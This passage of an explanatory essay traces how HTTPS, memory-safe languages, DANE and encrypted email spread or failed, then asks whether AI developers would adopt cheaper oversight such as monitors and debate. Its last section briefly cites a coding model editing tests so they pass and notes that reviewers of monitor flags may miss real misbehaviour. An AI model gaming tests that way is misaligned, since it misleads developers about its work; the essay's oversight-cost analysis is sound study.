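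He also cares about who checks the code. A maintainer reviewing C has to look for each of these mistakes by eye. With Rust, the compiler has already checked for them, so the maintainer can concentrate on whether the logic is right. This advantage matters more as the number of patches grows.

The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. LWN's *Quotes of the week* carries Kroah-Hartman's December 2025 announcement of the first catalogued vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. It could only cause a crash, and he pointed out that the team had issued 159 vulnerability entries for C code the same day. That ratio means little, because nearly all of the kernel's 40 million lines are in C, and even a badly written Rust component would have produced few of that day's entries. The kernel's leading maintainers gave a stronger sign at their 2025 meeting, when they decided that Rust was no longer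 an experiment and would stay.

Binder, the part of the kernel that lets Android programs communicate, is an exception to Kroah-Hartman's policy of using Rust for new code and leaving old code in C. It exists in both languages for now, and its maintainers plan to delete the C version once the Rust version can do everything it does. Developers still handle the rest of the old code by finding flaws and patching them. Though the same reports alarmed them about all of this code, they have changed languages only where the switch took little effort.

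The flaws that Mythos found make old C look less safe than that policy would suggest. Google's simulation assumed that a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average. At that rate, the share left after 20 years would be

$$e^{-20/2.5} \approx 0.0003$$

or three in every 10,000. It would be surprising, then, to find many twenty-year-old flaws in a few weeks of searching. Either the programs had an enormous number of flaws to begin with, or some kinds survive far longer than the average because nobody looks for them. This weakens the security argument for leaving old code alone. The practical argument is as strong as ever, since the maintainers who can't keep up with a few hundred small patches would also have to review the translation of millions of lines.

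## The case for pressure: browsers, hosting companies and governments

In early 2014, a site on plain HTTP looked normal in every major browser. By late 2018, Chrome showed "Not secure" next to its address, Google's search engine ranked it slightly lower, and it could no longer ask visitors for their location. Many site owners had HTTPS by then only because their hosting company had turned it on. In this explanation, a few companies that controlled browsers, search and hosting made HTTPS the default, and certificate prices mattered mainly because they limited how hard those companies could push. By contrast, the governments that wanted memory safety asked for it but did not require it.

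### From a ranking signal to a warning label

In August 2014, Google announced that its search engine would rank HTTPS pages slightly above similar HTTP pages. Google said the change affected fewer than 1% of searches and counted for less than the quality of the content, but that it might give HTTPS more weight later. Shops and publishers that depended on search traffic now stood to benefit directly from paying for a certificate.

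Browser makers also began to reserve features for HTTPS. Chromium Blog (2016) lists location, autofill for card details, push notifications and service workers among the features Chrome restricted. A service worker is a script that the browser keeps and runs on later visits, for example to make a page work offline. There was also a security reason to restrict service workers, because over plain HTTP an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi could insert one that would still control the site in the visitor's browser after the visitor went home.

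Speed became another incentive to adopt HTTPS. The IETF published HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, in May 2015. The specification allows unencrypted HTTP/2, but the main browsers supported only the encrypted kind. Sites therefore needed HTTPS for the best performance, although it had previously made pages slower to open.

A local newspaper with simple pages could ignore all of this. It was harder to ignore Chrome's warnings, which Google extended in steps:

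| Date | What Chrome did about plain HTTP |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Showed "Not secure" on pages that asked for passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | Showed it when a visitor typed anything into a page, and on every page in Incognito, the private browsing mode |
| July 2018 | Showed it on every page |
| 2021–22 | Offered an optional mode that warned before opening a page |
| First half of 2026 | Made that warning the default for users of Enhanced Safe Browsing, over a billion people |
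| October 2026 | Made it the default for everyone, on public sites |

Google first turned on each change for a small share of users. On 18 October 2017, the Chrome engineer Eric was still "eager to push the new Not Secure warnings to 100%" (*Chrome Field Trials*, 2017).

The first warning seems to have had an effect. Google reported in April 2017 that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% since January. Some of this would have happened anyway, because HTTPS was growing everywhere. The 141,000 long-popular sites that Aas and colleagues tracked provide another check:

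| Period | Net fall in sites without HTTPS | As a share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2015 – Jan 2016 | 5,862 | 9% |
| Jan 2016 – Feb 2017 | 7,769 | 14% |
| Feb 2017 – Jan 2018 | 18,396 | 38% |
| Jan 2018 – Jan 2019 | 9,753 | 32% |

Free certificates were available throughout 2016, but only 14% of the remaining sites switched in those 13 months. In the 11 months after the first warnings, 38% did. This is consistent with warnings mattering more than price. However, many hosts needed time to build free certificates into their systems, and a delayed effect of lower prices would look much the same. The number of remaining sites also fell quickly in late 2015, before Chrome showed these warnings and when almost none of the sites used Let's Encrypt.

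### Asking before the connection

In *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, a talk about Google's project to spread HTTPS, Schechter (2017) asked why Chrome had taken years to mark HTTP as "not secure". Google later explained in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) that a label was the strongest warning that wouldn't ruin browsing while a lot of traffic was still on HTTP.

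In 2015, when 55–70% of page loads used HTTP, a prompt before each one would have interrupted someone who opened 100 pages a day at least 55 times. If 2% of page loads use HTTP, the same person would see two prompts a day, and far fewer if the browser remembers the answers. When Google tested the prompt on a small group in 2025, the median user saw fewer than one a week.

People often overlook the label, and it appears only after the browser has sent the request, when an attacker may already have read or changed something. Willison (2021) quotes the Chromium team's plan for an optional mode that would warn users before connecting and might later become the default. 9to5Google (2023) reported in August that Google would soon make this mode the default in Incognito and was testing it on sites that Chrome identified as ones a user normally opened over HTTPS.

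Thompson and colleagues announced in October 2025 that Chrome would show its HTTP warning to all users from version 154, a year later. By then Google was releasing a version every two weeks, so version 154 came out on 22 September 2026. IT之家's *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布* described the warning as part of that release, but in October IT之家 reported that version 155 enabled it for everyone. A gradual rollout would explain the difference, and Google said on 21 October that the warning had reached all users.

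Chrome now tries HTTPS first. If that fails on a public site, it shows a full-page warning that lets the user continue or go back. If the user continues, Chrome shows the warning for that site again only if they haven't visited it for two weeks. Users can turn the warning off, and Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* explains that Chrome keeps any choice they made before the rollout.

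Most Chrome users seem to have seen few warnings in the first weeks. Help Net Security reports that under 1% of desktop users saw three or more in a week, and that the rate was lower on phones. Offices may see more of them. ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026) points out that a company's internal HTTP site can trigger the warning if it has an ordinary domain name. Google says that no other browser shows this warning by default to all users. It is too early to tell how many sites will switch to HTTPS because of it.

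### Companies that had not got round to it

Thompson and colleagues write that for many of the companies behind the most HTTP traffic, the move to HTTPS "simply has not received attention". Many used HTTP only for addresses that immediately redirect to an HTTPS page.

A bank might print bank.example on its cards and redirect browsers from http://bank.example to https://www.bank.example. Its customers would see only the encrypted page and never a "Not secure" label, but someone on the same café wifi could answer the first, unencrypted request and send a customer to a different site. Fixing this might take the bank an hour. Cheaper certificates wouldn't help, because the bank already has certificates and people who know how to install them. A browser warning might prompt the bank to act, because customers would see it and ask about it.

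Owners of private addresses such as 192.168.0.1 can't get a trusted certificate even if they want one, so Chrome doesn't warn about these addresses by default. The risk is also smaller, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

Some public sites could not switch to HTTPS either. A manufacturer might host a settings page that sends commands over HTTP to a device in the customer's home. Browsers block HTTPS pages from making such requests, so switching would have broken the product. Google recently added a permission that lets an HTTPS page contact local devices if the user agrees, so manufacturers could switch before the warnings began.

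### One decision for thousands of sites

Browsers put pressure on owners, but most owners of small sites didn't run their own servers. Mirian and colleagues describe HTTPS as an option rather than a default. Each owner had to know about it, want it, get a certificate and configure the server. The researchers found little relationship between a site's age and whether it used HTTPS. The choice of host mattered more, and they recommended that people who wanted more HTTPS focus on hosts and certificate authorities.

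On shared hosting, the host often controls the whole configuration. Before Let's Encrypt, many hosts offered no HTTPS at all or expected customers to upload their own certificates. By 2019, Aas and colleagues had counted around 200 hosting providers with Let's Encrypt built in. The largest was Unified Layer, the network behind Bluehost, HostGator and several other brands. It hosted nearly 34 million names with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of the publicly accessible names that had one. That was about one in six of the names the researchers could reach over HTTPS with a certificate from any CA.

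The control panel cPanel had even more influence. Its plugin accounted for about half of the names with Let's Encrypt certificates, and its own free certificates covered another 45 million. If the plugin's share was the same among the 124 million Let's Encrypt names that answered, then

$$0.5 \times 124 + 45 = 107 \text{ million}$$

out of 213 million HTTPS names got their certificates through one company's software. This overstates its share of actual websites, because cPanel also obtains certificates for helper addresses such as webmail.example.org, so one bakery may count several times. Each host also had to decide whether to turn the feature on. Even so, a few thousand decisions by hosts and one by cPanel probably did the work of tens of millions by site owners.

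Only part of the concentration came from defaults. The largest providers that set up certificates for every customer accounted for only 34% of the names with Let's Encrypt certificates. Many other names were at companies like Amazon and Digital Ocean, whose customers had chosen Let's Encrypt themselves.

### The federal order of 2015

A US government order that applied only to federal agencies provides something close to an experiment. In June 2015 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-15-13, which required every public federal website to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. Sites had to redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS and use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a setting that makes browsers use only HTTPS for that site in future.

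18F, a digital-services team in the government's General Services Administration, scanned about 1,000 executive-branch domains roughly once a week until January 2017. The share using HSTS rose from 2% when the order came out to 43% at the end of the scans. The shares that supported HTTPS and that redirected visitors to it both rose from a clear minority to a clear majority. For comparison, 18F cites an October 2016 scan of the million most popular sites by April King of Mozilla. About 33% supported HTTPS, 13% redirected visitors to it and 3% used HSTS, which is roughly where the government had started.

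Price doesn't explain the gap, because the same free certificates were available to everyone from December 2015. HSTS is a particularly good test of this, since a site that already has HTTPS can turn it on for free. Adoption also rose sharply in December 2016, the month of the deadline. Agencies knew that others were watching, because a public website, pulse.cio.gov, showed their progress and the Department of Homeland Security sent reports to their security chiefs.

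18F had promoted HTTPS inside the government and helped agencies adopt it, so it was judging its own work. The comparison also slightly favors the agencies, because they have IT staff and the owners of many of the million sites didn't. Large companies would be a fairer comparison, and 44 of the 100 top non-Google sites used HTTPS by default in February 2017. Agencies had done better than that on their main domains, though not enormously.

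Compliance was also incomplete. More than half of the main domains lacked HSTS at the deadline, and compliance was lower across some 26,000 subdomains, many of them abandoned or used only for testing. Busier sites did better. 18F looked at 1,700 that together received 475 million visits in 30 days, and thought a clear majority of the traffic to executive-branch sites was probably encrypted.

### Five documents about memory safety

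Governments approached memory-safe languages differently. US agencies published a series of recommendations to software makers:

| Date | Issued by | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Consider moving from C and C++ to memory-safe languages |
| December 2023 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), NSA, FBI and partners in four countries | Publish a memory-safety roadmap |
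| February 2024 | White House Office of the National Cyber Director | Choose memory-safe languages, above all for new products |
| October 2024, revised January 2025 | CISA and FBI | Publish the roadmap by 1 January 2026 |
| June 2025 | NSA and CISA | Adopt memory-safe languages gradually, starting with new code |

None of these had legal force. In CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), the agencies urged the senior executives of every software manufacturer to explain publicly how they would eliminate memory-safety vulnerabilities. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists what a roadmap should contain, including dated phases, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, developer training, and plans for code from outside suppliers. Customers could at least have held a company to a published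 plan.

The series gave manufacturers only one date to meet, and the request attached to it was much milder than the coverage suggested. TechRepublic's headline, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, goes well beyond the request, which was for a plan. In the October 2024 version, CISA and FBI called it "dangerous" for an existing product in critical infrastructure to have no published roadmap by 1 January 2026. After 78 public comments, they moved the date into a list of recommended actions. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) exempts products whose support will end before 2030 and is explicitly "non-binding".

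A manufacturer without a roadmap on 1 January 2026 had therefore not broken any rule. The agencies hadn't asked companies to file their roadmaps, and the document created no public tracker like pulse.cio.gov, where anyone could see who was behind. The best-documented moves to Rust in 2026 had other causes. Sumner rewrote Bun because AI had made it practical, and Kroah-Hartman argued for more Rust in Linux after weeks of dealing with security reports.

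The document might have mattered more if it had led to something binding. People in the industry saw it as a possible first step towards making software companies legally liable for flaws (Livesay, 2025, *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*). A company might publish a roadmap to protect itself from that liability. But a month later, CISA and the FBI were still complaining that many manufacturers used practices that let buffer overflows persist (Livesay, 2025, *CISA, FBI publish secure by design alert on memory safety*).

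Google and Microsoft had begun moving to memory-safe languages before governments started urging it. Android's shift began around 2019, three years before the NSA's first document on the subject. Microsoft's engineers argued publicly for Rust in 2019, and in September 2022 Mark Russinovich, the technical head of its cloud business, urged people to stop starting new projects in C and C++. The Windows kernel got its first Rust code in 2023, a few months after the NSA's paper, but the work must have started earlier. Most of the influence went from the companies to the agencies. The NSA cited the two companies' 70% figures as evidence, and in 2025 the agencies cited Android as a success.

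Government advice could still matter for slower companies, such as makers of industrial equipment that sell to utilities and public bodies. But someone who buys a pump controller usually can't tell what language its software is written in, whereas a browser can immediately detect whether a site offers HTTPS and warn every visitor. To apply similar pressure, a government would have to inspect the code or require companies to disclose the language.

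### Could anyone have pushed earlier?

One objection is that pressure works only once compliance is cheap. If Google had labelled every HTTP page "Not secure" in 2010, the label would have appeared on most of the web. Many owners of small sites would have waited to see whether anyone cared before paying for a certificate. Visitors would probably have learned to ignore the label or switched browsers.

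Much of the record supports this. Chrome's developers say they waited until HTTPS was common, and they still exempt addresses that can't get certificates. Aas and colleagues think most hosts would have found it difficult or impossible to offer automatic HTTPS if they had needed to pay for each certificate. In 2017, 18F advised agencies to use cheap or free certificates to close their remaining gaps in HTTPS. CISA and the FBI objected to new products written in C or C++ only where a memory-safe alternative was "readily available".

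The objection is weaker for large organisations. The White House issued its order six months before Let's Encrypt opened, but an ordinary certificate was already a minor expense for an agency. The agencies had lacked a reason to put HTTPS ahead of other work. The same was true in 2025 of the companies that still redirected from HTTP, even though compliance had been cheap for years.

Gatekeepers also made compliance easier. Mozilla employees started one of the two projects that became Let's Encrypt, and Google has been among its sponsors. Schechter describes Google's own project as methodically finding and dealing with the main obstacles to HTTPS. The permission for local devices is a recent example. The companies that later applied the pressure were therefore partly responsible for making compliance easier, so it is difficult to credit either the pressure or the easier compliance alone.

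The agencies that wanted memory-safety roadmaps had less help to offer. CISA and the FBI acknowledged that changing languages takes "significant time and resources", and suggested that companies start with new code and rewrite the riskiest existing code over time. DARPA is funding research into translating C to Rust automatically, but a manufacturer that wrote its roadmap in 2025 still had to pay for its own rewriting.

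## Which cause did most: what timing and failed alternatives show

Falling cost probably did most to spread HTTPS among small sites, though mainly because hosts switched it on for their customers. For the large sites that account for most page loads, cost had stopped mattering years earlier, and they adopted HTTPS because of some mixture of alarm and pressure. Cases where one of the causes was missing are especially useful evidence. DANE, a free alternative to certificate authorities, needed browsers to change first and never caught on for websites. Hardly anyone uses encrypted email, even though the software was free and the Snowden disclosures gave people the same reason to adopt it.

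### Predictions and the record

Each explanation implies something about who moves first, when they move, and what happens where its cause is absent.

| If this was decisive | We should see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sites that can easily pay move first | Broadly true, but 40% of the 10,000 most popular sites had no working HTTPS in August 2017 |
| Cost | Little growth before Let's Encrypt opened | True of small sites, false of page loads |
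| Cost | Free protections spread | False for DANE and encrypted email |
| Shocks | The most exposed services move first | True of Gmail and Yahoo |
| Shocks | Adoption jumps within months | True of Yahoo, false of small sites after Firesheep |
| Shocks | Nobody acts without one | False for Bun's move to Rust |
| Pressure | Whoever faces a rule or a default moves first | True of federal agencies and of some hosts' customers |
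| Pressure | Little growth before Chrome's warnings of 2017 | False: over half of desktop Chrome pages were already encrypted |
| Pressure | Protections that stay optional stay rare | True of encrypted email |

No explanation fits every row. Cost is a poor explanation for large sites, as shocks are for small ones, so it makes sense to look at the two groups separately.

### Let's Encrypt began before Snowden

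Let's Encrypt grew out of the work of two groups in 2012. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Alex Halderman, a University of Michigan professor, led one that was designing a way for servers to obtain and renew certificates automatically. The other, which Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla led at Mozilla, wanted to create a free, automated CA. Aas and colleagues write that the groups heard about each other, then joined forces and formed ISRG in May 2013, a few weeks before the first Snowden story.

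So the disclosures can't be why the founders started. Firesheep might be, since it came out earlier, in 2010, but the founders say they were responding to how hard HTTPS was for the people who ran servers, which they thought was why it was rare.

Snowden's disclosures may still have helped them finish. ISRG got its first funding commitments, from Akamai, Cisco, Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in late 2014, about 18 months after it was founded. By then companies had good reasons to be seen supporting encryption. In May 2014, for example, a leaked photograph showed NSA staff opening a box of Cisco equipment to tamper with it, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Aertsen and colleagues describe an "encryption rush" across the industry after the disclosures, but they offer this as background and don't test it.

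Besides money, ISRG was waiting for a way to get browsers to accept its certificates. A browser accepts a certificate only if it leads back to a root, a CA key on the browser's built-in list. Buying an existing root would have cost between $1 million and $8 million, and ISRG made a few offers but didn't complete a purchase. It could have had a new root added to the list, but many phones and computers would not have received the updated list for years. In October 2014 the CA IdenTrust agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt with its own root. ISRG announced the project that November, issued its first trusted certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public on 3 December.

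Much of this work would have taken time whatever Snowden did. If the disclosures brought the funding forward by a year, millions of small sites may have gotten HTTPS a year sooner, which is a substantial effect. But the effect could also be zero, and we can't tell from the dates alone.

### Large sites, small sites and their hosts

In August 2017, 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the other 990,000 in the top million. Either cost or pressure could explain this gap. Mirian and colleagues point out that popular sites have IT staff and also attract demands from customers and campaigners. Google published a list showing which of the top 100 sites used HTTPS.

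Less popular sites clearly cared more about price than top sites did. Let's Encrypt, which is free, had issued 17% of the certificates on less popular sites and 4% of those on top sites. When less popular sites changed certificate authority, 29% of the moves were to Let's Encrypt, compared with about 8% for top sites. But a site that changes certificate authority already has HTTPS, so these figures show that owners liked saving money without showing that price had kept them from adopting HTTPS.

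First certificates are more informative. Between the end of August and the middle of December 2017, 11% of the top sites acquired a valid certificate for the first time, compared with 4.9% of the others. Certificates had been free for 21 months by then, and most of the top sites could have paid for one at any time, so something other than price led them to switch that autumn. Pressure from Chrome, which extended its "Not secure" warning in October, is an obvious possible explanation, though the site owners weren't asked why they switched.

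Mirian and colleagues also checked whether sites with recently updated content were more likely to use HTTPS, and found almost no relationship. The host mattered much more:

| Host | Top 10,000 sites with HTTPS | Less popular sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 77% | 81% |
| OVH | 51% | 49% |
| Amazon | 71% | 60% |
| Google | 71% | 59% |
| Digital Ocean | 51% | 51% |
| Linode | 31% | 49% |
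| Sites that host themselves | 44% | 25% |

At Cloudflare and OVH, where HTTPS was automatic, small customers did as well as large ones. It's tempting to conclude that automatic HTTPS removes the disadvantage of being small, but Digital Ocean has no gap either, and it left the setup to its customers. At Linode, which sells a similar service, the less popular sites were well ahead. (OVH's low figures may reflect older sites, which its automatic setup did not necessarily cover.)

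These are correlations, and sites choose their hosts. It would be much better to compare the same customers before and after their host changes its policy, and the history of WordPress.com comes close to this. In January 2016, about a month after Let's Encrypt opened, WordPress.com accounted for 63.5% of domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, according to Aertsen and colleagues. Most of those bloggers had presumably joined earlier and for other reasons, so self-selection can't explain why they all got certificates at once. The Dutch domains that adopted Let's Encrypt were also mostly existing sites. In every month of its first year, the median age of .nl domains getting their first Let's Encrypt certificate was over two years.

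Free certificates and installation by the host both mattered here, since WordPress.com was unlikely to pay for certificates for all its bloggers, and most bloggers would never have installed even a free one themselves.

### DANE was free too

DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities) would have let sites do without certificate authorities (CAs). It relies on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the entries in DNS, the directory of site names. The operators of the directory's top level, the root, sign the key for .org. The operators of .org sign the key for example.org, whose owner can then sign the site's records. With DANE, one of those records contains the site's HTTPS key. A browser can confirm that the key is genuine by following the signatures down from the root, so nobody has to pay a CA.

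The operators of DNS signed its root in 2010, and the IETF published DANE in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened. In 2019 Aas and colleagues found that essentially no web servers used DANE and no major browser supported it.

Google had seriously considered DANE. For a while, Chrome accepted certificates that carried DNSSEC records inside them, and by October 2012 Adam Langley had written the code to support DANE itself, though ImperialViolet's *DANE stapled certificates* (2012) shows that he was already reconsidering the idea. ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015) gives his reasons for rejecting it. When Chrome looked up an unusual type of DNS record that was known to exist, the lookup failed for 4–5% of users, probably because equipment on their networks blocked it. Each extra lookup would also have slowed down the page. Carrying the records inside the certificate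 avoids both problems, but hardly any sites had used that feature, and Google removed it. DNSSEC also depended on 1024-bit keys, which browser makers had spent years eliminating from HTTPS because they were becoming too easy to break. Chris Palmer of Google wrote in December 2014 that DNSSEC had "not proven to be widely deployable".

Some engineers then tried to have the web server send its DANE records at the start of each connection, an effort that APNIC's *Whither DANE?* (2019) describes from the inside. The IETF couldn't agree on the details, and no browser maker was really interested.

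Rescorla, a founder of Let's Encrypt, explains the underlying problem in Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part III*. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors a day and 90% of them use a browser that supports DANE. If the shop relies on DANE alone, the other 100 see an alarming warning. So the shop also buys a $69 certificate, which every browser accepts. DANE is free, but it has saved the owner no money and added the trouble of setting up DNSSEC. Browser makers, meanwhile, see few sites using DANE and have little reason to support it.

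Let's Encrypt avoided this because of IdenTrust. A browser that did not recognize Let's Encrypt could follow the signatures on a site's certificate back to IdenTrust's root, which it already trusted, so the first site to use a Let's Encrypt certificate got the full benefit on the first day.

DANE's failure suggests that making a technology free achieves little unless browser makers accept it. They could stop DANE simply by doing nothing. But DANE also had technical problems, which make it hard to isolate the browser makers' effect. It relied on DNSSEC, which was difficult to set up, and its check failed for one user in twenty. The explanations for its failure also come from people with a stake in the outcome, since Langley worked on a browser that rejected DANE and Rescorla had helped to create its rival.

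Browsers accepted StartCom's free certificates, but few site owners bothered with the manual work they required. Together, the cases suggest that small sites needed certificates that were free, automatic and already trusted.

DANE has done somewhat better with mail servers, which usually have a clearer connection to DNS than a laptop on a hotel network does. By 2021 about three million domains used it for email, mostly because large hosts had set it up for them. But only 331 of the roughly 92,000 domains in Google's reports on Gmail traffic used it.

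### Encrypted email after Snowden

In December 2012 Snowden wrote anonymously to the journalist Glenn Greenwald and asked him to install PGP, a program for encrypting email. Greenwald didn't get round to it, even after Snowden sent him a video tutorial, and Snowden approached the film-maker Laura Poitras instead.

PGP was released in 1991, and free versions have been available for most of the time since. Like its main competitor, S/MIME, it provides end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the companies that carry it. Each person has to generate a pair of keys. The sender then needs the recipient's public key and a way to check that it belongs to the recipient.

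The disclosures increased interest in PGP. At the end of July 2013, The Daily Dot reported that people were adding 1,500 to 1,600 new keys a day to public directories, up from about 500 at the beginning of June. The man who compiled the numbers thought it was too early to interpret them. About a year after the first story, the rate had fallen to just over 1,100 a day, The Daily Dot reported. That was still about twice the old rate, but it amounts to only about 400,000 keys a year worldwide, and one person can create several. By comparison, Let's Encrypt certificates covered 4.3 million domains after one year.

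The best data on actual use of email encryption come from *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), which covers 81.6 million emails and 37,089 users at a large university. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used S/MIME or PGP, and only 0.06% of the emails were encrypted, or about 49,000 in 27 years. Even between S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, which is most of the tedious work, only 3.36% of emails were encrypted on average. Part of the reason was technical, since people who read their mail in several programs encrypted less.

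Surveys suggest that difficulty and indifference both matter. *Secure Email* (Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues, 2021) found that more than 60% of email users didn't know encryption tools existed, though about as many said that encrypting email was important. People who tried the tools struggled most with managing keys. *SoK* (2018), a review of the research, suggests that easier software would not be enough, because many users saw no need for encryption. In one activist organisation, many people thought using it routinely was paranoid.

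Some people can put up with bad software if they are motivated enough. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021) followed members of nine American social movement groups who had chosen to attend a PGP workshop. Between 6 and 40 months later, more than half were still using it. But people whose activism was riskier were less likely to have continued, the opposite of what we would expect if fear were the main reason to continue. Perhaps they had moved to apps such as Signal, or had stopped putting sensitive things in writing.

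Almost nobody encrypted email messages end to end, but mail companies did encrypt the connections between their servers. By late 2021, 81% of the mail leaving Gmail and 89% of the mail arriving there travelled over encrypted connections. The news about surveillance and the price of the software were the same for both kinds of encryption, but a few large companies could encrypt server connections for everyone without asking their users to do anything.

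Messaging apps show that end-to-end encryption can spread the same way. In April 2016 WhatsApp turned it on for all its users, about a billion people. The app generated the keys and exchanged them automatically, so most users had nothing to learn. WhatsApp supplied both convenience and a gatekeeper, so it is hard to say which of the two PGP mainly lacked.

### Do all three causes have to be present?

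The explanations can naturally be combined as stages. Shocks make people willing to act, falling costs make it possible, and gatekeepers get the remaining holdouts to adopt. The spread of HTTPS fits this sequence fairly well, with the Snowden leaks in 2013, free certificates in 2015 and browser warnings from 2017.

The account is false, though, if it treats every stage as necessary. Jarred Sumner moved Bun to Rust when AI made the move easy, with no particular emergency or requirement to do so. Gmail switched to HTTPS in 2010 though no gatekeeper had power over it. Federal agencies adopted HSTS because they were ordered to, not because it had become easier.

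A looser version treats the causes as partial substitutes. An organisation adopts a protection when

$$b + p > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit it expects for itself, $p$ is the penalty it expects for going without, and $c$ is the cost in money and work. A shock raises $b$, a gatekeeper raises $p$, and free certificates lower $c$. Take a shop owner who thinks HTTPS is worth $40 a year to her, when a certificate and an hour's work cost $120. She might adopt it because a scandal makes it seem worth $130, because a browser warning would lose her $90 in sales, or because automation cuts the cost to $10. Two smaller changes could also be enough together. On shared hosting the host makes this calculation instead, and the cost of one decision is spread over thousands of sites.

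This account fits all the cases above, but that is weak evidence for it. Nobody measured what shop owners thought HTTPS was worth in 2014, so one can always pick a value of $b$ afterwards that gives the right answer. A better test is its implication that a browser warning should have moved more sites to HTTPS at hosts where it was free than at hosts that charged for it. If GoDaddy's customers, who had to pay $75, responded to the warnings of January 2017 as strongly as similar customers of a host with free certificates, then the price wasn't holding many of them back.

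### Data that could separate the causes

Researchers could probably run that test now, because monthly scans of the million most popular sites go back to August 2015. Chrome's first warning is particularly useful because it appeared only on pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. If HTTPS rose from 30% to 45% over the next six months among sites with such pages, and from 30% to 38% among similar sites without them at the same hosts, the seven-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the warning's effect, since free certificates were equally available to both groups. The estimate might be slightly low, because some owners of sites without such pages would have heard that stricter warnings were coming and switched early.

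The effect of hosts can also be measured, because they introduced free certificates at different times. A researcher could group customers by the month their host made the change and compare each group with customers of hosts that hadn't yet made it. Comparing hosts that only offered a free certificate with those that installed one for every customer would show how much of the effect came from the price and how much from the default.

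Google's experiments measured how Chrome users reacted to the warnings, but not how site owners responded. Google tested each warning on a small share of users, so every site owner had some visitors in the test and some outside it. To measure owners' responses, Google would have had to pick sites at random and warn visitors only about those.

The Snowden disclosures are the hardest cause to test, since they reached everyone at about the same time. One could compare services named in the leaked documents, such as Yahoo and Wikipedia, with similar services that weren't. But the documents named few services, and the intelligence agencies hadn't chosen their examples at random. Monthly records of which sites used HTTPS, starting well before June 2013, would at least show whether adoption grew faster afterwards.

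## Would AI developers use oversight if it cost less?

AI developers would probably use an oversight technique that costs little and catches something they already want to stop. Google and Anthropic both use very cheap classifiers on Gemini and Claude, after their researchers cut the computing cost to a small fraction of what it had been. But these classifiers detect misuse, and they don't help anyone judge work that is too hard to check. Researchers designed debate for that purpose, but no developer is known to use it in a commercial product, and price doesn't seem to be the main reason.

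The best argument that lower prices would lead developers to use oversight is that they already have their own reasons to want it. A company whose coding model edits the tests so that they pass has a worse product to sell, so it wants some oversight even without an incident or a rule. A small shop had less at stake, since its certificate mainly protected its customers. The obstacle for AI developers is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every interaction with another model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first one. If the cost of checking fell to a hundredth of that, developers should need little persuasion to adopt it, just as hosts needed little to adopt HTTPS once certificates were free.

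### Five kinds of cost

Computing is only one part of the safety cost, and the parts weigh differently on each technique:

| | Debate | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Several model outputs per question | Another model reads the reasoning | Little beyond ordinary training |
| Delay | Several rounds before a verdict | Only if the monitor must approve each step | None for users |
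| False alarms | The judge rejects a correct answer | The monitor flags harmless work | Wrong labels count against correct answers |
| Lost capability | The model may learn less than it would from correct answers | The developer may have to choose a model that is easier to read | The part of the gap that the strong model fails to recover |
| Expert labour | Judges, or people to check an AI judge | People to review the flags | People to build tests with known answers |

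The delay depends on when the developer uses the technique. If it holds debates only during training, customers get their answers as quickly as before. Having a monitor read a model's reasoning after the work is finished also avoids a delay, but the monitor can then only report any damage, not prevent it.

Weak-to-strong training is cheap because a small model can label examples for very little money. Its main drawback is lost capability, since the larger model trained on those labels recovers only part of the gap between the two models. When Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method in 2023, GPT-4 recovered much of the gap on standard language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Few developers would accept that loss in a commercial model, however cheap the labels were.

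Developers already use weak supervision routinely in a looser sense, since they train models on ratings from people and from other models that are sometimes less capable. But no developer seems to have said that it relies on a strong model to learn correctly despite its supervisor's mistakes.

### A monitor for a million tasks a day

Suppose that a developer's model completes a million tasks a day and each costs ten cents to run. A monitor adds 5% to that and flags 0.1% of the tasks, and a person who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each flag. All of these inputs are assumptions. The monitor costs $5,000 a day in computing, and its 1,000 flags take

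$$1{,}000 \times \frac{10}{60} \approx 167 \text{ hours}$$

to review, which is a day's work for 21 people and costs another $10,000. So a monitor that nominally costs 5% of the $100,000 computing bill really costs 15%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Computing per day | Review per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Monitor is 50 times cheaper | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
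| Half as many flags | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten times as many flags | $5,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Each task costs $1 to run | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |

For short tasks, making the monitor 50 times cheaper saves about as much as halving the number of flags. For long jobs by AI agents, which can easily cost a dollar or more, the cost of computing matters most.

The reviewers' work would also be tedious. If ten of the million tasks involve serious misbehaviour and the monitor catches eight of them, reviewers will find one real case in every 125 flags, or about one every 21 hours of work. People who do this all day will probably start to miss real cases.

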